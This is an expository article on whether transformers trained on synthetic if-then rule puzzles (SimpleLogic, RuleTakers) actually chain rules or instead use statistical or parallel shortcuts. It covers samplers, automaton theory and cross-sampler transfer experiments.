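# Statistical shortcuts that imitate rule-chaining in trained language models

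## Rule sets, rule-chaining and the meaning of a shortcut

Rule-chaining means deriving a conclusion from given facts by applying if-then rules one after another. Many expert systems, the rule-based programs of early artificial intelligence, worked this way, and a short program can do it without error. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, on synthetic puzzles of this type. Each puzzle has a list of facts, a list of rules, and one statement that either follows from them or does not. The trained networks often answer more than 95 per cent of new puzzles correctly, but they may not do so by chaining rules. A network can reach the same answers by exploiting regularities in the collection of puzzles, or by computing the result of several rules at once. Researchers call both of these shortcuts.

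### Facts, rules and provability

The puzzles need only a small piece of logic. Its basic unit is the predicate, here a plain statement such as "Alice is kind" that is either true or false. A definite clause is a rule of the form A1 ∧ A2 ∧ … ∧ An → B, which means "if A1 and A2 and so on up to An, then B". It has exactly one conclusion and contains no "not". When n is zero the clause has no conditions, and B is simply a fact. (Some papers speak of Horn clauses, a slightly wider class that also includes clauses without a conclusion. For these puzzles the difference does not matter.)

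A problem consists of facts, rules and a query, which is a single predicate. Its label is True if the query is provable and False otherwise. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines provability recursively: a predicate is provable if it is a fact, or if some rule concludes it and every condition of that rule is itself provable. The paper uses only definite clauses because reasoning with arbitrary propositional formulas is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A program can solve a definite-clause problem in time proportional to its length.

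The standard procedure is forward chaining. Start with the facts as the stock of proved predicates, apply every rule whose conditions are all in the stock, add the conclusions, and repeat until a round adds nothing. Take a problem with the facts A and B and three rules:

- A ∧ B → C
- C → D
- D ∧ E → F

Let the query be D. In round one, only A ∧ B → C can fire, and it adds C. In round two, C → D fires and adds D. The query is now in the stock, so the label is True.

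Now let the query be F. The first two rounds go as before. In round three, the rule D ∧ E → F cannot be applied because E is missing, and no later round can add E because it is not a fact and no rule concludes it. The procedure halts with A, B, C and D, and the label is False. This label means only that F does not follow from the problem's rules and facts. Treating whatever cannot be derived as False is a convention that *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) calls the closed-world assumption.

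A proof tree records a successful derivation, with the query at the root. For D, the tree has D at the root, C below it (by the rule C → D), and the facts A and B below C as leaves (by the rule A ∧ B → C). Every path from root to leaf passes through two rules, so the tree has depth 2, which is also the number of forward-chaining rounds that D required. A query that is itself a fact has depth 0. If a query has several proofs, its reasoning depth is the depth of the shallowest one. Enström and colleagues define reasoning depth as the minimum number of rule applications. This is also 2 for D, but it can be larger than the tree's depth when the tree branches. For example, a conclusion that rests on two conditions, each derived from facts by one rule, takes three applications but has depth 2.

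An unprovable query has no finished proof tree to measure, and papers define its depth differently. Zhang and colleagues work backward from the query. For every possible attempt at a proof tree, they find the depth of its shallowest failing branch, then take the maximum over all attempts. F allows one attempt, which fails at E, one step below the root, so its depth is 1. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, count forward to the last round that proves a new predicate. This gives F a depth of 2, because D is proved in round two. They found that a dataset with equal numbers of unprovable problems at each backward depth is still heavily skewed toward shallow forward depths, which makes forward depth a clue to the label.

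### SimpleLogic and its two samplers

Most of the experiments use SimpleLogic, a space of small problems that Zhang and colleagues defined with these limits:

- 5 to 30 predicates per problem, from a fixed vocabulary of 150 adjectives;
- between 0 and 4 times as many rules as predicates, so at most 120;
- 1 to 3 conditions per rule;
- at least 1 fact, and at most as many facts as predicates;
- reasoning depth from 0 to 6.

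A fixed template turns each problem into rough English. One sample problem has more than sixty rules, such as "If tender, then hypocritical", along with the facts that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query "Alice is dull?" The answer is True at depth 3, because lonely implies tame, tame implies friendly, and friendly implies dull. The adjectives' ordinary meanings have no bearing on the puzzle, so anything a network has learned about lonely people doesn't help. The proof doesn't need the other rules, but a solver can't tell which ones those are until it has found the proof.

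Giving every problem in this space the same chance of being drawn would produce a dataset with almost no small problems, because the number of possible problems grows so quickly with size. With 30 predicates there are 122,670 possible rules (30 conclusions, each with 4,089 possible sets of one to three conditions from the other 29 predicates), so each further rule multiplies the number of possible rule lists by more than 100,000. Zhang and colleagues calculate that over 99.99 per cent of uniform draws would have 30 predicates and 120 rules, the largest size allowed. They wrote two other samplers to get a spread of sizes.

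Rule-Priority (RP) builds the problem first and works out the answer afterwards:

1. Draw the number of predicates uniformly between 5 and 30, and pick that many adjectives.
2. Draw the number of rules and the number of facts uniformly from their permitted ranges.
3. Build each rule by choosing 1 to 3 predicates as conditions and a different one as conclusion.
4. Pick the facts and the query at random from the predicates.
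5. Run forward chaining to find the label.

Label-Priority (LP) goes the other way, and fixes the answers before any rule exists:

1. Draw the predicates as in RP, sort them into a random number of levels, and give each a random label, True or False.
2. For every predicate above the bottom level, add a rule whose conditions come from the level just below and have the same label as the predicate.
3. Add random further rules as distractors, but reject any rule that leads from all-True conditions to a False conclusion.
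4. Take the True predicates of the bottom level as the facts.
5. Pick a query at random. Its label is already there.

LP could generate the small problem above by labeling A, B, C and D True and E and F False, then putting C on the second level, D on the third and everything else at the bottom. Step 2 can then produce A ∧ B → C and C → D, and it can add D ∧ E → F as a distractor because E is False. The pre-assigned labels are always correct. Each True predicate above the bottom has a rule with True conditions one level down, so chaining from the facts reaches it. No rule has only True conditions and a False conclusion, so chaining never reaches a False predicate.

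Vompa and Tammet describe problems from the RP sampler as entangled graphs, and those from the LP sampler as a hierarchical backbone obscured by distractor rules. In their counts, the number of randomly generated problems falls exponentially with proof depth, even when every problem has 30 predicates, 30 rules and 3 facts. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew 80,000 problems at each depth from 0 to 6, or 560,000 per sampler.

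Zhang and colleagues hold that both samplers can reach every problem in SimpleLogic. This is easy to see for RP, but the LP procedure, as printed, looks slightly narrower. Suppose A is the only fact, B follows from A, and C has a single rule that needs both A and B. LP cannot generate this problem because C's conditions would have to come from one level, and A and B are on different levels. The gap matters little to their argument, which needs only that the correct way of solving a problem is the same whichever sampler produced it.

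### Layers as a budget of steps

A transformer converts a text into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block. For each position in the text, an attention head computes a set of weights over the positions and adds a mix of their information, in proportion to those weights, to the vector at that position. The feed-forward block then transforms each vector separately. Roughly, attention moves information between positions and the feed-forward block computes with it. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) points out that, because a layer processes all positions in parallel, the number of sequential steps grows with the number of layers and not with the length of the input.

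This matters for chaining because a network must establish C before it can apply C → D. In a network that chains, attention in one layer could bring the rule A ∧ B → C the information that A and B are proved, and that layer's feed-forward block could mark C as proved. The next layer could then do the same for D. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it works this way, with one round of chaining per layer. Vompa and Tammet measure time in layers and reason that if each layer allows one scan across the problem, a network that chains cannot reliably solve problems deeper than its number of layers. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model whose base version has 12 layers, so problems of depth 6 are well within this limit.

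The budget applies to direct answers, where the network outputs True or False without writing anything first. With written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, the network writes out intermediate steps before answering. It runs the whole stack again for each token, with the text it has already written as part of the input, so it can carry out many more sequential steps.

### Three ways of being right

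Suppose a network answers the query D with True. It may have chained rules, first deriving C from A and B and then deriving D from C.

It may instead have used a statistical shortcut. Problems with many rules more often have the label True, because an extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, and a network can learn to answer from the number of rules. Zhang and colleagues use the term statistical feature for any such summary of a problem that correlates with its label. A network that relied only on the number of rules would probably answer False to both D and F, since three is a small number of rules. It would be right about F and wrong about D, without using the content of any rule. The general notion of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that does well on test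 data of the same kind as the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. On test pictures where location no longer matched shape, accuracy dropped to chance, because the network had learned location and ignored shape.

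A parallel shortcut uses the rules without going through them in order. One way to build it is rule composition, which merges A → B and B → C into A → C without first establishing whether A holds. Vompa and Tammet give the example of a fact A and a chain of four rules from A to E. One scan across the problem can merge neighbouring rules into A → C, B → D and C → E. A second scan merges A → C and C → E into A → E, and applying that rule to the fact A proves E. Chaining would have taken four rounds. Each scan doubles the distance that a merged rule spans, so the saving grows with the length of the chain. Liu and colleagues, who studied machines that update a state step by step, define a shortcut as a network that reproduces the machine's states exactly, on every input, with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

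The word "shortcut" therefore names both a procedure that by definition fails once the data change and one that is correct by definition. Vompa and Tammet use "shortcut learning" for both. The two overlap partly because, as Liu and colleagues explain, training may leave a parallel shortcut half-learned. For example, a shallow network can decide whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones by adding up all the ones at once and then converting the total to odd or even. This is exact if the conversion is right for every total. If some totals were rare in training, the network may convert them wrongly, and it then fails on unfamiliar data much as a statistical shortcut does.

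The distinction determines what an experiment can detect. A transfer test, which trains a network on RP problems and tests it on LP problems or the reverse, can expose a statistical shortcut, because the correlations differ between the samplers while the logic does not. Test scores cannot distinguish chaining from an exact parallel shortcut, because both always give the right answer. Success on problems deeper than the number of layers would count against chaining one rule per layer, but otherwise the evidence has to come from inside the network. That evidence is not always clear. Researchers have found attention patterns and activations that resemble a proof tree in networks whose answers do not depend on chaining, even though a network that merges A → B with B → C does not need to establish B, as a chaining network must. It remains to explain how far a network can merge steps, and why one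 that takes a shortcut can look from the inside as if it were chaining rules.

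## What a transformer of fixed depth can compute without stepping through a chain

Zhang and colleagues used their hand-set weights to prove that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps of forward chaining. In their design, the first layer parses the text, each middle layer performs one step of chaining, and the last layer outputs the answer. They also programmed the 12-layer version, which correctly answered all problems of depth 10 or less.

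### A BERT that chains by construction

The design stores facts and rules in the same format. Each predicate has a signature, a random list of about sixty numbers, and Zhang and colleagues redraw the signatures until no two are too similar. At the end of each rule's text, the parsing layer stores the rule as four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a signature and a truth value. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true, and a fact such as A becomes the rule "True → A".

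In each reasoning layer, three attention heads, one per condition slot, compare the signature in their slot with the conclusion of every rule in the problem. A matching conclusion that is already proved gets the highest score, a matching but unproved one gets a lower score, and one with a different predicate gets the lowest. If the scores are scaled up enough, nearly all the attention goes to the highest-scoring conclusion, and the head copies its truth value. The copied value is between 0.8 and 1.0 if some rule or fact has proved the condition, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise.

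The feed-forward block adds up the three numbers. The sum is at least 2.4 if all three conditions are proved and at most 2.2 if any is unproved, so a cutoff between 2.2 and 2.4 separates the two cases. The block writes the result, 1 or 0, into the conclusion slot, where the heads of the next layer can read it. With the facts A and B and the rules A ∧ B → C and C → D, the first reasoning layer marks C as proved and the next marks D. Every reasoning layer has the same weights, since each performs the same round.

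The theorem proves that such weights exist, but not that training would find them. Zhang and colleagues leave that question to their experiments. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors on sample problems, and any weights that answer those samples correctly will do. This particular design covers n − 2 steps with n layers, but other circuits can cover more steps in fewer layers.

### Merging the steps of an automaton

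Liu and colleagues worked out how far a network can merge steps when it runs a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. A fixed table δ determines each next state from the current state and the symbol read, so the state after step t is q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), where σ_t is the symbol read at that step. Since each state depends on the one before, the computation looks as sequential as a chain of rules.

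The way around this is to work with functions instead of states. Each symbol determines a transition function, which lists, for every state the machine might be in, the state it would move to. Reading eight symbols means applying eight such functions, f1 to f8, one after another to the starting state. Function composition is associative, which means that the grouping makes no difference to the result. A network can therefore merge neighbours in parallel:

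- Round 1 produces f1f2, f3f4, f5f6 and f7f8.
- Round 2 produces f1f2f3f4 and f5f6f7f8.
- Round 3 produces the single function f1f2f3f4f5f6f7f8.

Applying this last function to the starting state gives the final state after three rounds instead of eight. The network has computed the sequence's effect on every possible state without first computing which states the machine passes through. A sequence of T symbols takes log2 T rounds, rounded up, so 100 symbols take seven rounds and 1,000 take ten.

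The merged functions never get bigger. On a machine with five states, each function is a list of five entries, and so is the composition of any two. Liu and colleagues prove that, for inputs of length T, a transformer can run any finite automaton this way with a number of layers proportional to log T and a feed-forward width proportional to the square of the number of states. The bound on width matters because a shallow network of unlimited width could memorize the answer for every possible input sequence.

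### When a fixed number of layers is enough

Some automata, such as the parity machine, need only one layer. This machine has two states, even and odd, and switches between them each time it reads a 1. On the input 10110, starting from even, it passes through odd, odd, even, odd and odd. A transformer can compute all these states in parallel. At each position, attention averages the symbols so far with equal weight. The average and the position together determine the count of ones, and the feed-forward block takes the remainder when that count is divided by 2. At the last position the average is 3/5, so the count is 3, the remainder is 1 and the state is odd. The counts along the sequence are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and their remainders, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, match the machine's states.

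Counting works here because the order of the symbols doesn't matter, but with more layers it can also work when order does matter. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a machine whose state is a position on a ring and a direction of travel. The symbol "advance" moves it one place in its current direction, and "reverse" flips the direction. If the ring has three places, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the machine starts at 0 facing forward, the sequence advance, advance, reverse, advance takes it to 1, then 2, then back to 1. A shallow circuit first counts the reversals before each "advance" and takes the remainder by 2, which gives the directions forward, forward and backward. It then adds +1, +1 and −1 and takes the remainder by 3, which gives the final position, 1. Two counters are enough for a sequence of any length if the second receives the output of the first.

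By the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, every finite automaton can be broken down into a series of elementary parts, each of which receives the input along with the states of the parts before it. The elementary parts are memory cells that hold the last value written to them, counters that wrap around at a prime number, and certain groups of rearrangements whose result depends on order and which do not break down further. An automaton that needs only memory cells and counters is called solvable. A few layers are enough for each memory cell or counter, and the number of parts depends on the automaton, not on the length of the input. So for any solvable automaton, a fixed number of layers can handle sequences of any length. Liu and colleagues' general bounds allow the width to grow exponentially with the number of states, but particular automata can be run by much smaller networks. For a walker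 on a line with a wall at each end, they found a two-layer design that works however long the line is.

The simplest unsolvable case is keeping track of five objects as someone rearranges them. Liu and colleagues show that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can do this for all lengths, unless the circuit classes TC0 and NC1 are the same. TC0 contains what circuits of fixed depth can compute when their gates can take majority votes, and NC1 what circuits of logarithmic depth can compute with ordinary logic gates. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that, on the same assumption, an idealized transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with the input can run exactly the solvable finite automata. If the number of bits of precision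 stays fixed as the input grows, a transformer with standard attention can, on the usual analysis, handle only the easiest class of problems, which corresponds to variables that a program writes once and never changes.

### What training finds

Liu and colleagues then trained networks similar to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 19 automata, including parity, walks between walls and rearrangements of five objects. The networks had between 1 and 16 layers and read random sequences of 100 symbols, with the correct state after every symbol as the training target. They saw at most a million of at least 2^100 possible sequences, so memorizing them would not have helped. On similar new sequences, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent for every automaton, including the five-object one. With at most 16 layers, the networks could not have reached this accuracy on 100 steps by computing one step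 per layer.

These figures come from the best of 20 training runs, however, and some runs lost accuracy as training continued. Automata in which the order of inputs matters needed deeper networks, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the networks found the circuits from their proofs, but they did examine attention patterns for the walk between walls. One head in the first layer spread its attention evenly, as a counter would, and heads in the fourth layer picked out the latest visits to the left and right walls, as in their two-layer design.

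The same networks did badly on data that differed from the training data. In training on parity, each symbol was a 1 with probability one half, so a sequence of 100 symbols with 80 ones would almost never appear. When Liu and colleagues raised or lowered that probability, accuracy fell, most of all for numbers of ones that were rare in training. This fits a network that counts the ones correctly but has learned whether a count is odd or even only for familiar counts. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, stayed at 100 per cent on both tests.

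Liu and colleagues tried several remedies for the loss of accuracy on longer sequences. Randomly shifting the position labels during training, so that the network had met all the positions it would see later, helped but did not restore full accuracy. Removing the labels had a similar effect. A transformer trained to write out the state after each symbol, with its attention biased toward recent text, kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences and on shifted counts. However, it does this by returning to the sequential procedure, one step per symbol, and so loses the speed of the shallow circuit.

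The 2026 paper on the state-tracking hierarchy reports more severe failures on longer inputs. Its networks, with 275 million parameters, were trained on problems with 8 to 256 updates to a set of variables, then tested on up to 64,000 updates. Transformers without position labels failed as soon as the problems exceeded the training lengths. Those with rotary position encoding, a common modern scheme, worked up to about ten times the training length. When the updates included swapping the values of two variables, which is as hard as rearranging five objects, the transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths. Liu and colleagues probably succeeded on five objects partly because their networks received detailed feedback. When they hid a growing share of the intermediate states during training on that task, their transformers no longer found good solutions, but the LSTM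 still did.

Trained models can also fail on problems that are solvable in a fixed number of layers. Tracking variables that change by adding a number to themselves is one such problem, but the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models fell to chance on it, and on swaps, once the inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

### Which algorithm a trained network adopts

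High accuracy does not reveal which shallow circuit a network uses. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside the networks to identify it. They used GPT-2 models and models from the open Pythia family, some already trained on ordinary text and some randomly initialized. They trained them to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each step of a sequence of 100 rearrangements. For each candidate algorithm, they predicted the results of two kinds of measurement.

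Li and colleagues first used probes, simple classifiers that try to read the current arrangement from the activations at each layer. The number of steps whose results a probe can read should grow by one with each layer if the network simulates one step per layer, and double if it merges neighbours. They then used activation patching. They ran the network on a sequence whose first rearrangement they had changed, overwrote part of its activations with those from the original sequence, and checked whether the original answer came back. If it did, the overwritten part still carried information that the network needed. In a network that merges neighbours, the stretch of early positions that no longer matters should double in length with each layer.

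Both measurements pointed to pairwise merging. Some networks merged neighbouring rearrangements directly, much as in Liu and colleagues' construction. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used merging to find the right one among those left. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation and no fixed-depth circuit for the whole task, although such a circuit exists for three objects, where the task is equivalent to the ring of three places with a direction.

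The networks that merged directly also showed sparse, tree-shaped attention in their later layers. The tree shows which stretches of the sequence the network has merged, not the successive states of the objects. A network can therefore have tree-shaped attention without going through the states in order.

Which of the two versions a network learned was partly a matter of chance, since changing only the order of the training data could switch it from one to the other. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pythia models mostly merged directly if they had been pretrained on text and mostly computed parity first if they had not. Training a network on parity alone beforehand made it more likely to learn the parity-first version. Direct merging generalized better to longer sequences, but both versions failed abruptly at some point past the training length.

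There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to rule-chaining. Li and colleagues stress that their measurements test for results that a given algorithm must produce, but that other algorithms could produce too. Their sequences were also much longer than their networks were deep, so the networks could not have solved the task by taking one step per layer. BERT on SimpleLogic has 12 layers for at most 6 steps, and the automaton experiments don't show whether a network with layers to spare would merge, chain, or do neither.

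### Merging rules

Rules merge in much the same way as transition functions. In Vompa and Tammet's example of a chain from A to E, two rounds of merging replace four rounds of forward chaining. The second round also adds rules that the query does not need, such as B → E. These extra rules do little harm as long as every rule has a single condition. The problem is then to determine whether a path of rules leads from some fact to the query. Each merged rule links one predicate directly to another, and 30 predicates allow only 870 such rules (30 starting points times 29 destinations). Merged rules, like the transition functions of an automaton, therefore fit into a space that does not grow with the length of the chain.

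Rules with several conditions lose this property. Suppose the rules are A ∧ B → C, D ∧ E → A, and F ∧ G → B. Merging them gives D ∧ E ∧ F ∧ G → C, which has four conditions where each original had two. If three rules conclude A and three conclude B, there are nine merged rules for C. With no limit on the number of conditions, 30 predicates allow about 16 billion rules. Forward chaining avoids this growth because it only has to store which of the 30 predicates it has proved.

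A network could in principle keep only the merged rules it will need, but Vompa and Tammet point out that choosing a good merging order is NP-hard in general. They expect composition to be most useful on problems from the LP sampler, where the main rules all run from one level to the next.

Complexity theory gives a more general limit. Deciding whether a query follows from a set of definite clauses (Horn deduction) is P-complete, meaning that it can be solved in polynomial time and that every other problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it with little computation. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and modest numerical precision can compute only what TC0 circuits can. If one such transformer design handled Horn deduction at every problem size, TC0 circuits could solve every polynomial-time problem, which hardly anyone believes. Vompa and Tammet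 conclude that a fixed-depth network would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial to cover the worst cases. Letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the problem size, as rule composition does, would probably not be enough either, because researchers expect P-complete problems to be hard to parallelize.

The limit from P-completeness concerns worst cases among problems of unbounded size. SimpleLogic is finite, with at most 30 predicates and a depth of at most 6 per problem, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that a BERT with eight layers can solve all of its problems exactly. P-completeness therefore does not explain why a 12-layer BERT fails on SimpleLogic.

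Vompa and Tammet also tested whether the number of conditions matters for trained networks by training small transformers of different depths on RP problems. They adjusted the training data to weaken statistical cues and added written derivations as a training target. The table gives the accuracy of the networks' direct answers on new RP problems of depth 5, for networks with vectors of 256 numbers. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

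| Layers | One condition per rule | Two conditions per rule | Three conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 80% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

The shallow networks did far better on rules with one condition, as expected if they were composing rules. If they could chain only one round per layer, the networks in the first two rows would run out of layers at depth 5 however many conditions the rules had. Widening the vectors from 128 to 512 numbers raised the four-layer networks' scores from 63 to 72 per cent on rules with three conditions but did not significantly improve the eight-layer networks. This also fits composition, because a network with too few layers to chain needs room for many merged rules. Layer-by-layer readings of the activations in eight-layer networks also hint at composition for rules with one condition.

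Composition alone cannot explain the top row, however, because two rounds of merging cover only four rules and these problems need five. Some of the 84 per cent may come from statistical cues that survived the adjustment of the training data, or from problems where working out part of the chain was enough for a good guess. Vompa and Tammet suspect that their networks mix more than one procedure. They also found that matching the accuracy of written reasoning took many more layers than forward chaining needs in theory, so even their deeper networks had not simply learned Zhang and colleagues' construction.

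## Experiments that train on one way of sampling problems and test on another

A high score on familiar kinds of problem is weak evidence that a trained network is chaining rules, because networks can solve rule puzzles by more than one procedure. Such scores looked like strong evidence in 2020, when Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to judge statements against short lists of facts and rules in simple English. The best models answered 99 per cent of new problems correctly, including some that needed longer chains than any in training.

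### The soft reasoners of 2020

Clark and colleagues generated their problems with a program. Each problem had up to 16 facts and 9 rules about people or animals, in sentences such as "All rough people are green". Some contained "not", which SimpleLogic excludes. The five datasets differed in the maximum depth of their questions. At depth 0, the model only had to look up the statement among the facts. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the models on questions from the deepest dataset.

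| Greatest depth in training | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

The bottom row was the main evidence for the claim that transformers can act as limited "soft theorem provers". The other two rows include scores far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most questions at the greater depths were provable statements, and a model trained only on short proofs tended to answer False to anything it could not settle in a few steps. A solver that chains rules correctly but stops early would make the same mistakes, so these rows are also compatible with some real chaining.

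Clark and colleagues claimed only that the models reproduced the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, and they left open whether the models were "actually" reasoning. Two of their tests supported that caution. In one, they took 5,904 provable statements and deleted sentences from the problem one at a time. When the deleted sentence was essential to every proof, the answer should have changed from True to False, and it did in 81 per cent of cases. In the rest, the model still answered True although no proof remained, which a chaining program never does. The other test used hand-written rules about electrical circuits. On the largest of these rule sets, the model trained to the greatest depth scored 76.7 per cent, while the model trained only to depth 1 scored 97.5 per cent. Clark and colleagues traced nearly all the failures to a type of question that their generator rarely produced, and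 warned that such blind spots could be hard to foresee.

The design blocked one shortcut by giving each rule set equal numbers of true and false questions, so the number of rules could not predict the answer. But about half of the unprovable statements were ones that no rule concluded, and a model could reject those by searching the conclusions for the query, without any chaining. Apart from the hand-written problems and some paraphrases, the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems and differed only in their greater depth, so the model could still use any regularity in how the generator built its rule sets.

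### BERT across the two samplers

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues used the same logic but changed how the problems were generated. They split each of their two datasets of 560,000 problems into training, validation and test parts, and trained BERT-base on the RP problems, the LP problems, or a mixture, for 20 passes through the data. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at each reasoning depth. LP* is a variant of LP that none of the models were trained on.

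| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on both | Trained on both, tested on LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
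| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

A network that had learned either chaining or an exact parallel shortcut for the whole of SimpleLogic would have scored the same in every column, but BERT did not. Averaged over the seven depths, the LP-trained model got 0.3 per cent of LP problems wrong and a third of RP problems wrong.

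The two directions of transfer failed in different ways. RP-trained BERT stayed above 99 per cent on LP up to depth 2 and was still at 96 per cent at depth 3. This fits a network that chains two or three steps correctly, or merges that many rules, and relies on statistical cues at greater depths. It doesn't prove that the network works this way, because some of the cues in RP problems also hold in LP problems, where a larger number of rules likewise goes with the label True. LP-trained BERT showed no sign of sound reasoning even on shallow problems. On RP problems it fell to 66.9 per cent at depth 1, where any provable query can be proved by applying one rule. Its accuracy then rose from 53.0 per cent at depth 2 to 69.2 per cent at depth 6. Chaining does not get easier as chains get longer, so the rise probably reflects some correlation that makes its guesses more accurate on deep RP problems.

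Training on problems from both samplers does not seem to have made BERT learn the logic. The mixture-trained model did well on both, with 95.6 per cent at depth 6. Zhang and colleagues then made a new sampler, LP*, by adjusting LP to raise the expected number of alternative proof trees, that is, of different derivations of the same predicate. Vompa and Tammet describe LP* as LP with more cyclic dependencies, in which rules lead from a predicate back to itself, as A → B and B → A do. The two descriptions probably concern the same change, since an extra rule that concludes something already provable will often close a loop. The extra derivations make no difference to a chaining program, because it adds each predicate to its stock only once. On LP*, BERT's accuracy fell to 80.3 per cent at depth 3 and 55.2 per cent at depth 6.

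This result limits what a successful transfer test can establish. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped after training on the mixture, BERT's scores on RP and LP would have looked like evidence of a general procedure, but a small change to one sampler undermined that evidence. They found no sign that adding more samplers would eventually teach BERT to reason, although the mixture is only one way of adding them.

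### How much the rule count explains

A failed transfer shows that a network relies on something specific to its training data, but doesn't identify what that is. Zhang and colleagues tested one candidate, the number of rules. In RP, problems with more than 40 rules are labelled True more often than False, because adding rules can only make more statements provable. At 80 rules, 92.7 per cent of the labels are True.

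They built a balanced version of RP by sampling ten times as many problems as they needed, 5.6 million, and discarding the surplus. In what remained, half the labels were True at each rule count up to 80, and the spread of rule counts was the same as before. They left larger problems alone because balancing up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times the original computation. About 90 per cent of RP problems have at most 80 rules, so the correction covers most of the dataset. At depth 6, the accuracies in per cent were:

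| Trained on | Tested on RP | Tested on balanced RP | Tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced RP | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

RP-trained BERT lost 7.2 points when tested on problems where the rule count didn't predict the answer. The model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points between RP and balanced RP, although its training data had no such correlation except in the largest problems. The balanced problems therefore seem to be somewhat harder for other reasons. Many of the problems discarded in balancing had a lot of rules and the label True, and these may often be easy because they have several proofs. Zhang and colleagues' claim that only reliance on the rule count can explain the drop is therefore a little too strong. Allowing for the other reasons leaves a drop of between four and five points, which is still good evidence that BERT used the rule count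 or something that varies with it. The effect was concentrated in the deeper problems, and at depths 0 to 3 the RP-trained model lost less than two points.

Training on balanced data also improved transfer. Accuracy on LP rose from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent at depth 6, and from 75.0 to 81.3 per cent at depth 5. LP-trained BERT scored 99.0 per cent on the same depth-6 problems, so removing one feature closed about a quarter of the gap. The rest may be due to other statistical features or to a chaining or merging procedure that BERT only partly learned, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Later experiments corrected the training data for several features at once.

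### Training budget, coverage and optimization

Lack of capacity cannot explain these failures, because a 12-layer BERT with the hand-set weights described earlier solves every SimpleLogic problem. There are other explanations that do not seem to involve shortcuts.

Too little training is an unlikely explanation for the LP-trained BERT's poor transfer. Training changes the weights in response to errors, and this model already got 99.7 per cent of its problems right, so it had few errors left to learn from. The RP-trained model had more room to improve, since it still got 4.5 per cent of depth-6 problems wrong, and it transferred better.

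The training data may also have failed to cover the problem space, although Zhang and colleagues hold that each sampler can reach all of it. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) shows how little it guarantees that a sampler can reach every problem. In its example, a learner sees pairs of random binary numbers and must learn either "left is at least as large as right" or "left is larger than right". The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. For 50-digit binary numbers, this happens about once in 10^15 random pairs, so no learner can reliably tell the rules apart from fewer examples than that, even though every pair is equally likely to appear. Zhang and colleagues' datasets of 560,000 problems each are likewise tiny samples of a huge space.

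György and colleagues define exact learning as being correct on every input, and show that this is the same as doing well on the worst possible test distribution. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on problems like those in the training set, which is a much weaker goal. On this view, any general-purpose learner would be expected to fail as BERT did, and training on RP and testing on LP tries only one of the distributions on which a model might fail. The analogy with the two numbers is imperfect, however, because the learner that picks the wrong rule there errs on only a tiny fraction of cases. BERT erred on more than 40% of the depth-6 problems from LP, a sampler that nobody had designed to be difficult.

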